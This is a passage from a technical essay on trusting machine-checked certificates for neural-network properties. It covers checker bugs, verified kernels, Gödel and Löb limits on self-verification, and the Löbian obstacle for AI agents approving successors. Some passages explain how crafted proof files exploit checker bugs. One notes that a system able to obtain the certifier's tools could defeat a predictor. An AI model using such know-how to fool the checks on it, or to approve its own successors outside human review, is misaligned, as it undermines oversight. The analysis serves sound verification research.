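where r is the share of the false proofs accepted by the first checker that the second also accepts. If p and q are both one in a thousand and r is 10%, a false proof passes both checkers one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as independence would suggest. If the second checker is a copy of the first, r is 100% and the second checker adds nothing.

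Failures overlap in the arena's results, where six of the nine unreliable checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Judging by their names, two pairs of these six probably share code, so a fairer count is four projects: nanoclo, vow, lazylean and metalean. If their failures were independent, the chance of all four failing the same test would be less than one in 10,000, given how many tests each one failed. They failed together because some rules of Lean's logic are easy to get wrong, and different programmers make the same mistakes.

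Shared code is easier to spot. Rubinstein's six kernels were two builds of the official C++ kernel, plus nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the C++ code and is not really independent. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche. So the six kernels amount to about three separate designs. That is still good protection for an honestly written proof.

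The numbers p and q are not useful against an adversary, because an attacker does not submit random false proofs. Someone who knows of one bug in each checker can write a single file that exploits both, as Kumar's did. De Moura points out that this still took two distinct bugs, so the second checker made the attack harder, but only users with current versions of both checkers were safe.

The certifier can run a stored proof through new checkers as they appear, so an attack has to work against every later version as well. The certifier can also pick a checker that whoever wrote the proof could not have predicted. But no number of checkers will help if all of them receive the wrong network file or the wrong limit on how far the inputs may change.

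### Proving a checker correct

Testing and comparing checkers can find bugs but can't show that there are none. Showing this requires proving that the checker accepts only valid proofs, and such a proof is too long to trust unless a proof assistant checks it.

Milawa, which Jared Davis completed in 2009, shows how a very simple checker can be used to verify a powerful one. Its core, about 2,000 lines of Lisp code, accepts only proofs written in tiny steps. Such proofs quickly become enormous, so Davis wrote a second checker that accepts larger steps. He then used the core to prove that whenever the second checker accepts a proof, a proof in tiny steps also exists. The second checker could then safely be used in place of the core. Davis repeated this with stronger and stronger checkers until the last one was a full theorem prover with automatic search.

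Each link in the chain shows only that the new checker proves nothing the core could not have proved. It does not show that the core's logic is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out such a proof. A mistake in the core would therefore undermine every later checker. To address this, Magnus Myreen and Davis used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove the core sound in 2014. Their proof also covered the machine code of the Lisp system that runs the core.

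In 2006 John Harrison made a more direct attempt, using HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. Gödel's theorem ruled out a direct proof of consistency, so he produced two proofs, each with a slight change to the logic. For the first, he removed the axiom that an infinite set exists from the logic being examined, and HOL Light proved the rest consistent. For the second, he left that logic whole and gave HOL Light an extra axiom, which asserts that a much larger set exists and allowed it to prove the original logic consistent.

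Neither result would persuade someone who already doubted HOL Light's logic, but the work was useful because it tested the programming. Almost all the reasoning is the same in both versions, and a coding mistake in the inference rules would have blocked both. In principle, a bug in the running copy of HOL Light could have let a false correctness proof through, but only if that proof used the faulty step.

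**Candle**, from 2022, closes a gap in Harrison's work. He had verified a hand-written model of the kernel, but HOL Light runs compiled OCaml code. Candle is a new version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Candle's developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem its machine code outputs is valid.

**Lean4Lean** is Mario Carneiro's attempt to do the same for Lean. It combines a checker written in Lean with a precise account of Lean's logic, and the plan is to prove that the checker implements the logic correctly. In July the proof did not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura notes that completing that part would have exposed the bug, which is good evidence that verification finds real errors. By December there were rumours that AI had finished the proof, but nobody had published it.

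Breitner did not want to wait, so at the end of July he began work with Claude on a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It would have guaranteed each accepted proof without anyone having to verify the checker, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. The successful program, con-leche, instead comes with one proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

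The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that set theory contains objects for which all the theorems are true. Since no model can make a contradiction true, con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. The proof also addresses the concern that Lean's logic might be flawed. Comparing several checkers cannot address this concern, because they all implement the same logic.

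| System | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Milawa | Stronger checkers prove nothing new; the core prints only true statements | HOL4 is sound; the processor matches its model |
| HOL Light (Harrison) | The logic without infinity is consistent; so is the full logic, given a larger set | The model matches the code; HOL Light made no error in this proof; definitions are not covered |
| Candle | The machine code outputs only valid theorems | HOL4 is sound; a large enough set exists; the processor matches its model |
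| Lean4Lean | No complete published proof | Not yet applicable |
| con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | The set theory is consistent; the official Lean kernel checked the proof correctly; Lean's compiler works |

Con-leche relies on the official kernel, although that kernel's bugs were the reason for writing con-leche. Despite this apparent circularity, an error would require a kernel bug that the correctness proof happens to exploit. Nanoda also accepts a large test file in the arena named con-leche, which is presumably this development.

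De Moura reports that con-leche, a verified checker, executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. So verification does not necessarily make a checker as slow as Imarabou, the verified checker for Marabou's proofs.

### Verifying the tool instead of each verdict

The same methods can apply to the network verifier. In 2026 researchers used Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs about code, to verify the partitioning engine of the neural network verifier VeRAPAk. The engine divides the set of inputs into smaller regions for the rest of the tool to examine, and its most dangerous possible mistake is to leave some inputs out of every region.

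A small gap between regions can lead the tool to certify a false bound. The altered toy network's output has a spike for x1 between 0.501 and 0.509. Suppose a faulty engine divides the square into boxes with x1 from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5, and from 0.51 to 1. The spike's three extra ReLUs cancel out or stay at zero in every box, so straight-line bounds keep y below 2.5, as they did for the original network. The tool would then report that y never exceeds 2.5, although it reaches 3.01 in the missing strip. Every bound would be correct, so rechecking the bounds would not reveal the mistake. A proof that the regions always cover the whole input set rules out this mistake for every network and property.

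Verifying the tool avoids the need to certify each verdict, so nobody has to store terabytes of proof or spend hours checking it, and users benefit on every run. But the proof may need repairs whenever the developers change the code, and it covers only the verified component. In VeRAPAk, the parts that judge each region remain unverified. Desmartin and colleagues thought a full proof of Marabou close to infeasible, so verifying one critical component at a time is a sensible compromise.

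The Dafny proof also has a larger trusted base than a Lean proof would. Dafny translates the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. It accepts the solver's result without checking it in a small kernel. A presentation by Lean's developers, who build a competing tool, fairly describes Dafny's trusted base as "vast". A bug in the translation or the solver could make a false claim about the engine appear proved.

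### What remains in the trusted base

No checker can confirm **the specification**, because only a person can judge whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes clause by clause through the five theorems in Alpöge's release, which take up about twenty lines. The statement of the original hypothesis comes from Mathlib, but the release has its own statements of the generalised version. In two of those, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros of the functions involved. With "at least zero" instead of "greater than zero", either statement would have been false.

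Statements about networks are much harder to read because they include the networks themselves. A theorem about one ACAS Xu network includes about 13,000 weights, and nobody can confirm by eye that they are the right ones. The certifier can read the input and output conditions, but has to rely on hashes and a trusted translation for the network itself.

**Axioms** are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and for Alpöge's five theorems it lists only Lean's three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why this list is worth reading. The company found a text-handling function whose compiled code gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. Its researchers combined the two answers to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short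 "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean marked as correct. The kernel had no bug. The proof used an option that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom, and this axiom appeared in the list. Lean's developers have since fixed the function.

Running compiled code is an especially tempting option for neural networks, because Lean's kernel is very slow at the arithmetic that bounds require. However, an axiom from compiled code adds Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base. If a certificate's list of axioms contains anything beyond the three standard ones, the certifier should find out what each extra axiom assumes.

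**The compiler** also matters when the proof uses only standard axioms, because the checker is a compiled program. Con-ron exists for this reason. It is written in Rust, and its developers proved that it follows con-leche's algorithm. To fool both checkers, a bug would have to affect the Lean and Rust compilers in the same way, which is very unlikely. Candle and Milawa avoid the problem more thoroughly, since their proofs extend to the machine code.

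Hardware can fail during a check, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Running the check again on different machines, as dozens of people did for the Riemann hypothesis, makes this risk negligible. Repeating the check doesn't guard against errors in the processor that runs the certified network, which has to compute correctly every time the network is used.

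## What a reasoning system can prove about itself

Harrison used HOL Light to prove its own logic consistent, but he had to either remove an axiom from the logic being checked or add one to the logic used for the proof. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes a change like this necessary for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic. This matters for certification because every formal certificate depends on the consistency of the theory used to prove it.

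### Gödel's theorem and its conditions

For a theory T, let Con(T) be its consistency statement, the arithmetical sentence that no T-proof ends in 0 = 1. Gödel's theorem says that T does not prove Con(T) if four conditions hold:

1. A machine can list T's axioms.
2. T is consistent.
3. T includes Robinson arithmetic, which has the basic rules for adding 1, for addition and for multiplication, but no induction.
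4. Con(T) describes T's axioms and rules in the ordinary way.

*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) reviews what happens when some of these conditions fail. The last condition is easy to overlook. Solomon Feferman found a formula that picks out exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic but does not correspond to a procedure for listing them, and Peano arithmetic proves the "consistency statement" built from that formula. Whether a system has proved itself consistent therefore depends on exactly which sentence it proved.

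### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, answers a more general question: for which statements can T prove that they are true if T proves them? Let □P be the arithmetical sentence "T proves P". Löb's argument needs three facts about □, known as the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions:

- **A.** If T proves P, then T proves □P. A proof is a finite string, so T can check it.
- **B.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P gives a proof of Q.
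- **C.** T proves □P → □□P. T can carry out the reasoning behind A itself.

Löb's theorem says that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then P." Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers guarantees that there is such a sentence, so T proves L ↔ (□L → P). Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of these:

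| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | Definition of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Step 1 and A |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Step 2 and B |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Step 3 and B |
| 5 | □L → □□L | C |
| 6 | □L → □P | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → P | Step 6 and the assumption □P → P |
| 8 | L | Step 7 and the definition of L |
| 9 | □L | Step 8 and A |
| 10 | P | Steps 7 and 9 |

Gödel's theorem follows if we choose 0 = 1 for P. Con(T) is the statement that □(0 = 1) is false. Since T proves that 0 = 1 is false, Con(T) is equivalent in T to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, and T would be inconsistent. Theories as weak as Robinson arithmetic may not satisfy A, B and C, so Gödel's theorem needs a harder proof for them.

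The toy network shows what Löb's theorem rules out. The claim y ≤ 1.9 is false, because y = 2 when both inputs are 1, and T can prove this by calculating y. But T cannot prove that it will never prove y ≤ 1.9. An inconsistent theory proves every claim, so a proof that T never proves this one would also prove that T is consistent.

For any particular string s, T can still prove "if s is a T-proof of P, then P". If s is such a proof, T can prove P by following the same steps. If it isn't, T can confirm this by checking s, and the conditional holds because its "if" part is false. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits this observation to Gödel. A checker likewise examines one certificate at a time, so it needs no general theorem about its own theory. Löb's theorem limits only blanket approval of proofs not yet written, which becomes a problem when a system has to approve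 a successor that will write its own proofs.

### Why a theory's word for itself is worth little

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. It proves both A and not A for some statement A, and the usual rules then lead to any statement Q, because A gives "A or Q", and "A or Q" together with not A gives Q. A theory that meets Gödel's three conditions other than consistency can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

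Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, points out that anyone who doubts a system's consistency would hardly be reassured by the system's own proof of it. Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, likewise calls such a proof useless. For him, the important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no theory can prove the consistency of every other consistent theory.

Reassurance that Peano arithmetic is consistent has to come from outside it. Set theory proves it consistent by constructing the whole numbers and showing that they satisfy all its axioms. In 2010 the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky nevertheless suggested in a lecture that Peano arithmetic might be inconsistent. About a year later Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that even a small part of a much weaker theory was inconsistent, but he withdrew the proof after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently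 found a fatal error.

Someone who distrusts infinite sets can turn to Gerhard Gentzen's 1930s proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. As Chow presents it, the proof adds one principle to a very cautious theory of finite calculation. The principle concerns lists of lists, nested to any finite depth and arranged in a certain order. If a program produces a sequence of these lists that never goes up in the order, the sequence eventually stops changing. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this principle, but Gentzen's theory cannot prove much of what Peano arithmetic can, so neither theory contains the other. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of Con(T) within T or any part of it, but not a proof on different grounds. Likewise, a certifier can list a theory's consistency in the trusted base and say why people believe it.

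### What one certificate needs

A theory T only needs to be consistent for its proof of a claim like y ≤ 2.5 to guarantee that the claim is true. Artemov (2026) gives the general form of the argument in *Provability of Consistency*. Suppose T proves y ≤ 2.5 but the claim is false. Then some input in the square gives a larger y, and T can prove that too by calculating the output. T therefore proves a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

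This contradiction is not much longer than the certificate. It consists of the certificate, one run of the network written out in full, and a final step that combines them. For a small network and a certificate of a million symbols, it might be enough to know that T has no contradiction shorter than two million symbols. If the shortest contradiction in T were 10^100 symbols long, T would be inconsistent, but this certificate would still be correct.

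Let Con(T, n) be the bounded consistency statement that no T-proof of n symbols or fewer ends in 0 = 1. Whenever Con(T, n) is true, T can prove it by checking every string of up to n symbols, but even if the only symbols are 0 and 1, there are about 10^301 strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

A much shorter proof shows that T's axioms are true and that its rules derive only true statements from true ones, so 0 = 1 has no proof. This requires a definition of "true" within T. Alfred Tarski showed that T cannot define truth for every sentence of arithmetic, but a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those. Pudlák used such partial definitions to show that many theories, including Peano arithmetic and standard set theory, have proofs of Con(T, n) whose length is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

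### Why the proof cannot be very short

Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that, for some fixed ε > 0, every T-proof of Con(T, n) has at least n^ε symbols. His argument adapts Gödel's original one, using the sentence D(n), "T has no proof of this sentence with n symbols or fewer."

- If T had such a proof, T could check it and prove that it exists. That would refute D(n), so T would be inconsistent. Since T is consistent, D(n) is true, and its shortest proof has more than n symbols.
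- T can carry out the same reasoning in a short proof. A proof of D(n) within n symbols would lead to a contradiction of at most about n^k symbols, for some fixed k. So Con(T, n^k) implies D(n), and T needs only a few more lines to show it.
- A proof of Con(T, n^k) therefore can't be much shorter than n. If m = n^k, a proof of Con(T, m) needs roughly m^(1/k) symbols or more.

If a proof may name an object after showing that one exists, the upper and lower bounds on the length of the shortest proof are closer together. The shortest proof then has at least about n/(log n)² symbols and, for suitable theories with finitely many axioms, at most a fixed multiple of n.

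Gödel's theorem follows from Friedman's limit. Suppose T had a general proof that Con(T, n) holds for every n. Substituting a particular number for n would then prove that instance, adding only about log n to the length, the space needed to write the number. Say the general proof has a billion symbols, ε is 1/10 and n is 2^1,000. Writing n takes a few thousand symbols at most, so this instance would have a proof of just over a billion symbols, but Friedman's limit requires at least 2^100, or about 10^30. A longer general proof would fail in the same way at a larger n, because n^ε eventually exceeds any fixed length plus log n, so T has no general proof.

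Pudlák calls this a roundabout way to reach Gödel's theorem, but it shows that the theorem also has consequences for proofs of bounded length. For any chosen n, a theory T can prove Con(T, n), the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, but larger values of n require longer proofs. Proving Con(T, n) is enough for a system that never acts on a proof longer than n symbols, since it rules out every contradiction the system could meet.

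T's own proof of Con(T, n) does not solve the problem of trust, because T would also prove Con(T, n), and quickly, if it had a contradiction within n symbols. A proof shorter than Friedman's limit would show that T is inconsistent, since the limit applies to every consistent theory of this kind. A sceptic needs a proof in some other theory, preferably a weaker one with fewer assumptions to doubt.

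### Short proofs in a weaker theory

Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is a stronger theory T such that the length of the shortest S-proof of Con(T, n) grows faster than any polynomial in n. He also thinks this probably happens whenever T proves Con(S). For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) would have no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of PA plus the axiom Con(PA).

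Proving the conjecture would be extremely hard, because it would also prove P ≠ NP. It would also prove the stronger claim that some problems in NP have unsolvable instances with no short, easily checkable proof of unsolvability. If every unsolvable instance had such a proof, a single theory would have polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of every theory in the class that Pudlák considers. The conjecture also implies that some theories with infinitely many axioms lack polynomial-length proofs even of their own bounded consistency.

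It is hard to say exactly how much stronger T must be. Pavel Hrubeš showed that S can have short proofs of the bounded consistency of a stronger system, formed by adding to S a true axiom that S cannot prove. His axiom is an artificial sentence that refers to itself. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a more natural example.

Peano arithmetic is the union of a series of fragments that allow induction for increasingly complex formulas. Ordinary consistency means that every fragment is consistent. Slow consistency means that, for every x, fragment x is consistent if the computation of F(x) finishes, where F is a function that grows extraordinarily fast. The computation finishes for every x, so the extra condition excludes no fragments. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that it always finishes, so within Peano arithmetic slow consistency is a weaker claim than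 ordinary consistency.

Slow consistency is still too strong for Peano arithmetic to prove. Freund and Pakhomov show that Peano arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of the theory formed by adding slow consistency to Peano arithmetic. This addition makes the theory only very slightly stronger, and reaching Con(PA) takes infinitely many such additions. They also show that their method can't reach Con(PA), so Pudlák's conjecture about Con(PA) is unaffected.

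Chow asks whom these bounded proofs could convince. He imagines someone who accepts only a weak theory S and numbers small enough to write down, and who wants to know whether it is worth searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If Pudlák is right about S, any S-proof we can show her rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. Suppose that ruling out contradictions of up to n symbols takes a proof of 2^√n symbols. A proof of a trillion symbols would then rule out contradictions of only up to about 1,600 symbols, and she could reasonably keep searching for longer ones.

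### Theories that do prove their own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies only to theories that contain a certain amount of arithmetic, and Dan Willard spent decades studying theories that stay just below that amount. His paper *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) describes giving a theory an extra axiom that amounts to "I am consistent". The axiom states that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the theory's other axioms together with this one. Such an axiom is easy to write, but adding it to Peano arithmetic produces an inconsistent theory, because the new theory proves its own consistency and still meets the theorem's other conditions.

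To avoid this, the theory must leave out some basic facts about how numbers grow. It can state and use particular sums and products, but it cannot prove that every sum or product exists. How much it must leave out also depends on what counts as a proof. Ordinary proofs can establish a lemma and then use it. Tableau proofs assume the conclusion is false and break that assumption into parts until every branch contains a contradiction. Both kinds prove the same theorems, but tableau proofs are often much longer.

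| What the theory proves always exists | Proofs covered by its consistency claim | Can it prove the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| None of x + 1, x + y and x × y | Ordinary | Some theories can |
| x + 1 | Ordinary | No natural theory can |
| x + 1 and x + y | Tableau | Some theories can |
| x + 1, x + y and x × y | Tableau | Most cannot |

Small changes to the proof system can remove the exceptions. "P or not P" is already a theorem in the tableau system, so making it an axiom adds no new theorems. Willard shows that this change still removes the exception for theories with addition, because it shortens proofs enough for Gödel's argument to work again.

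These theories can still prove a great deal. For any extension of Peano arithmetic, Willard can construct a theory that proves its own consistency and a version of each of that extension's theorems of the form "every number has this checkable property". But the self-referring axiom is artificial. Pakhomov built a more natural example, a weak theory of sets. It has a separate axiom for each whole number, stating that the number exists, but it cannot prove that every number has a next one.

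Any contradiction in Pakhomov's theory would have a finite proof, which could use only finitely many of its axioms. A large enough finite collection of sets satisfies those axioms, so they can't contradict each other. The theory is just strong enough to carry out a version of this argument about itself. Peano arithmetic can't do the same, because no finite collection of numbers contains a next number for each of its members.

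A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits has a largest number, so giving up "every number has a next one" may be less drastic than it sounds. The greater difficulty for a certifier, which Chow describes, is that we know Willard's theories are consistent because he proved it in stronger theories, and the "I am consistent" axiom adds nothing to that evidence.

### Proving consistency one proof at a time

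Sergei Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency after all. David Hilbert, who made consistency proofs a goal of mathematics in the 1920s, was concerned with actual finite proofs. According to Artemov, Hilbert therefore understood consistency as an endless series of statements, each saying that a particular derivation D contains no contradiction. Proving the whole series requires a procedure that produces a proof for any given D, and a proof that the procedure always works. Artemov calls this combination a selector proof.

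His procedure uses the same partial definitions of truth as the bounded proofs. It finds the most complex formula in D, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and proves line by line that everything in D is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it is not in D. Peano arithmetic proves that this procedure succeeds for every D. That theorem is correct and does not conflict with Gödel's.

Artemov also argues that the usual consistency sentence, Con(PA), is too strong. The whole numbers satisfy the axioms of Peano arithmetic, but so do some structures with extra elements larger than every whole number. In some of those structures, an extra element counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, so Con(PA) is false there, even though the element corresponds to no real proof. In his view, this is why Con(PA) has no proof in Peano arithmetic, and its unprovability has no bearing on real proofs.

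Gadsby's work contains the main technical objection, though he takes no side on what selector proofs mean for consistency. He shows that T has a selector proof of another theory W's consistency exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). If W is T itself, this becomes Con(T) → Con(T), which is trivially true. So every theory with a modest amount of arithmetic has a selector proof of its own consistency, and a very simple procedure supplies one:

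1. Check whether D is a proof of 0 = 1.
2. If it is not, write out the check as a proof of that fact.
3. If it is, T is inconsistent, so use D to prove that D is not a proof of 0 = 1.

T can prove that this procedure always produces a valid proof. But the procedure would succeed even if T were inconsistent, so its success is not evidence that T is consistent.

Artemov discusses this procedure and calls it "gerrymandered". He replies that a consistency proof must also contain a sound informal argument, which would fail if the theory were inconsistent, and that formalising the argument only confirms that it uses no outside axioms. His own procedure comes from such an argument. But then all the reassurance comes from the informal argument. That argument depends on the axioms being true, including induction for formulas of every complexity, so someone who doubts those axioms has no reason to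 accept it.

Each statement in the series is also easy to check without Artemov's procedure, because we can read the last line of the given proof to confirm that it is not 0 = 1. A guarantee about all proofs in advance would be more useful, but Peano arithmetic cannot move from "each of these statements is provable" to "all of these statements are true" without an added assumption that it is consistent. Artemov shows that selector proofs add no theorems to Peano arithmetic, so Löb's theorem applies as before. The barrier therefore remains for a system meant to approve all its future proofs, although Artemov concludes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. A system that checks its proofs one at a time never faced that barrier.

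### Programs that run their own predictor

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern what a theory can prove, and a related argument concerns what a verifier can predict in limited time. Suppose a program A takes the code of any other program and predicts, within t steps, whether that program will output "safe" or "unsafe". We can then build a program D that contains a copy of A. D uses a standard programming technique to reconstruct its own code, runs A on that code, and outputs the opposite of A's prediction, so A is wrong about D. If t is a billion, D needs a billion steps and perhaps a few thousand more.

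A predictor allowed two billion steps could run D and read its output. But someone could then build a new version of D around that predictor. So for every time limit t, no predictor that finishes within t is right about all programs that run slightly longer.

If A is allowed to answer "don't know", it can avoid mistakes, but it still cannot predict every output. For example, D could be changed to output "unsafe" if A predicts "safe", and "safe" otherwise. Either definite answer would be wrong, so an A that never makes mistakes must answer "don't know", and D then outputs "safe". Anyone who knows that A never makes mistakes can work out D's output, although A cannot report it.

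Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a similar result without a time limit. Their system A judges whether programs halt on every input, and it may abstain. They construct a program Q that takes as input a program P and a record of A's run on P. If the record shows that A approved P, Q runs P on that same input and returns a different answer. Otherwise Q stops. If A is accurate, it approves only programs that always halt, so Q always halts too. But A can never approve Q, because Q, given its own code and the record of that approval, would have to return an answer different from its own.

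They conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as good as humans at every such problem. Here "trusted" means that people assume the system is accurate, and this assumption is their only advantage over it. A second AI system that made the same assumption about A could also prove that the program halts. The result therefore distinguishes what a system can prove from what those who trust it can prove, and the paper states that it does not aim to separate human reasoning from AI systems in general.

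The time-bounded argument does not affect ordinary verification of a particular network, because it requires a program that contains the verifier and runs longer than the verifier does. An ACAS Xu network contains no verifier, and one run takes about 13,000 multiplications, while the certifier can allow the verifier billions of times as many steps. The argument becomes relevant if the system being examined can run programs and obtain the certifier's tools, because it could then behave as D does.

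### Instances too complex to certify

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, instead measures the system's size by Kolmogorov complexity. A string x has complexity K(x) = n if the shortest program that prints it is n bits long. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have complexity close to a million bits. In Hasan's setting, x encodes an input to an AI system, the system's output and a policy, such as a minimum stopping distance. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy.

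His theorem concerns a fixed theory T that proves only true statements. For every n above some threshold, T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. If T could prove such statements, a program could search through all T-proofs until it found a proof of one and then output the x in it. Suppose this program takes 100,000 bits, plus a few dozen to specify n. If n is 101,000, the program is shorter than n bits, so the x it outputs has K(x) < n, and T would have proved a false statement.

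Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a certain complexity. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The statement that T cannot prove has two parts, P(x) and K(x) > n, and it is unprovable only because T cannot prove K(x) > n. T may still be able to prove P(x) alone.

For example, let P(x) mean "x ends in 0". Half of all strings of any given length satisfy P, so it meets Hasan's assumption that compliant instances are plentiful, and most of the long ones have high complexity. T can still prove P(x) for every one of them, because the proof needs only the last digit. The same is true of any policy that a program can check on a given input and output, such as one about stopping distance. If no program can decide compliance, some true instances lack proofs, but that follows from Turing's work and does not depend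 on complexity.

Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is good advice for the practical reasons that apply to all certificates, but it would not get around the limit he describes, because nobody could attach a proof of P(x) if T had none.

A certifier can therefore have a complete proof of a complex network's properties. At 32 bits each, the 13,000 weights of an ACAS Xu network take up about 416,000 bits, and it may be impossible to describe the trained weights in far fewer. In the example with a search program of 100,000 bits, T could never prove that the network is that complex. Verifiers have still settled all ten standard ACAS Xu properties, without having to prove how complex the network was.

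## Approving a successor or an updated version

A system that approves a successor has to trust proofs that nobody has written yet. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The simplest version of such an agent runs into Löb's theorem, a problem now known as the Löbian obstacle.

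### The step that fails

Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T and takes an action b only if it has a T-proof of Safe(b), the statement that b does no harm. It could build a faster successor that follows the same rule. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent first needs a T-proof that everything the successor does will be safe. The natural argument has four steps:

1. The successor's code lets it take an action b only if it has a T-proof of Safe(b).
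2. So if the successor takes action b, T proves Safe(b).
3. If T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
4. So every action the successor takes is safe.

Step 3 fails. It has the form □P → P, and by Löb's theorem, T proves such a statement only if T proves P. Step 3 must be provable for every possible action, so T would have to prove in advance that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. The parent can therefore prove that its successor will have a safety proof for everything it does, but not that those actions will be safe.

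This problem arises even if the successor is no cleverer than its parent. An exact copy causes it, and so does the agent's own future self if the agent's current plan relies on proofs it has yet to find.

### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest repair gives the successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic. T1 adds to T0 the axioms that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T100 can complete step 3 for a successor that uses T99, which can approve a successor that uses T98. After 100 handovers, the current agent uses T0 and cannot approve a successor that also uses T0.

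Starting at a higher level allows more successors, but the chain still ends. A system that uses a theory combining all the finite levels can approve a successor at any one of them. However, that successor has to be at a definite level, say the millionth, and each one after it has to be at a lower level.

The loss of strength would hardly matter for a claim like y ≤ 2.5 about the toy network, which even T0 can prove, but the line of successors eventually ends. An outside approver who accepts set theory can approve an unlimited line of successors that reason in Peano arithmetic, because set theory proves that all the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. The limit affects a system that must approve its successor itself, using a theory no stronger than the successor's.

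### Repairs that keep the same theory

**Parametric polymorphism** lets parent and successor share a theory by making the countdown indefinite. In a simple version, the theory has a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom scheme under which any statement the theory proves about κ also holds for κ − 1, provided κ is above zero. Each agent must prove that everything stays safe for the next κ steps. The successor will have a proof of this when it acts one step later, so the parent can conclude that everything stays safe for κ − 1 steps from then, or κ steps from now. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the parent relies on a slightly weaker statement than the one its successor proves.

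A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* notes that such an agent can always approve another like itself and never discovers anything about κ. However, no agent in the line can prove that things will stay safe forever, although an outsider can do so by showing that the axioms hold whatever number κ stands for.

**Probabilistic self-trust** requires high confidence instead of proof. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove, but an agent could still be 99.9% confident in step 3. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome.

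Each handover carries some chance of error. If each one independently has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the probability that the first 100 all go well is about 90%. Doubts about whether each new program follows its specification add up in this way, but doubts about T do not, because if T is sound for one generation, it is sound for all of them.

**Logical induction**, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a way to compute probabilities for mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and ensures that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. One consequence is a form of self-trust. Roughly, the system's present probability for a statement, given that its later probability will be above 90%, is also at least about 90%. But this holds only in the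 long run, and the theory gives no useful bound on how long the probabilities take to become reliable. Logical induction is therefore a poor basis for a certificate, which has to be right about one particular successor.

### When proofs have limited length

Real systems search only for proofs up to some length. □ₖP means "T proves P in at most k symbols". Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for this setting in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let P(k) be a statement about a number k. If T has a single proof that, for every k, □ₖP(k) implies P(k), then T proves P(k) for all k above some threshold.

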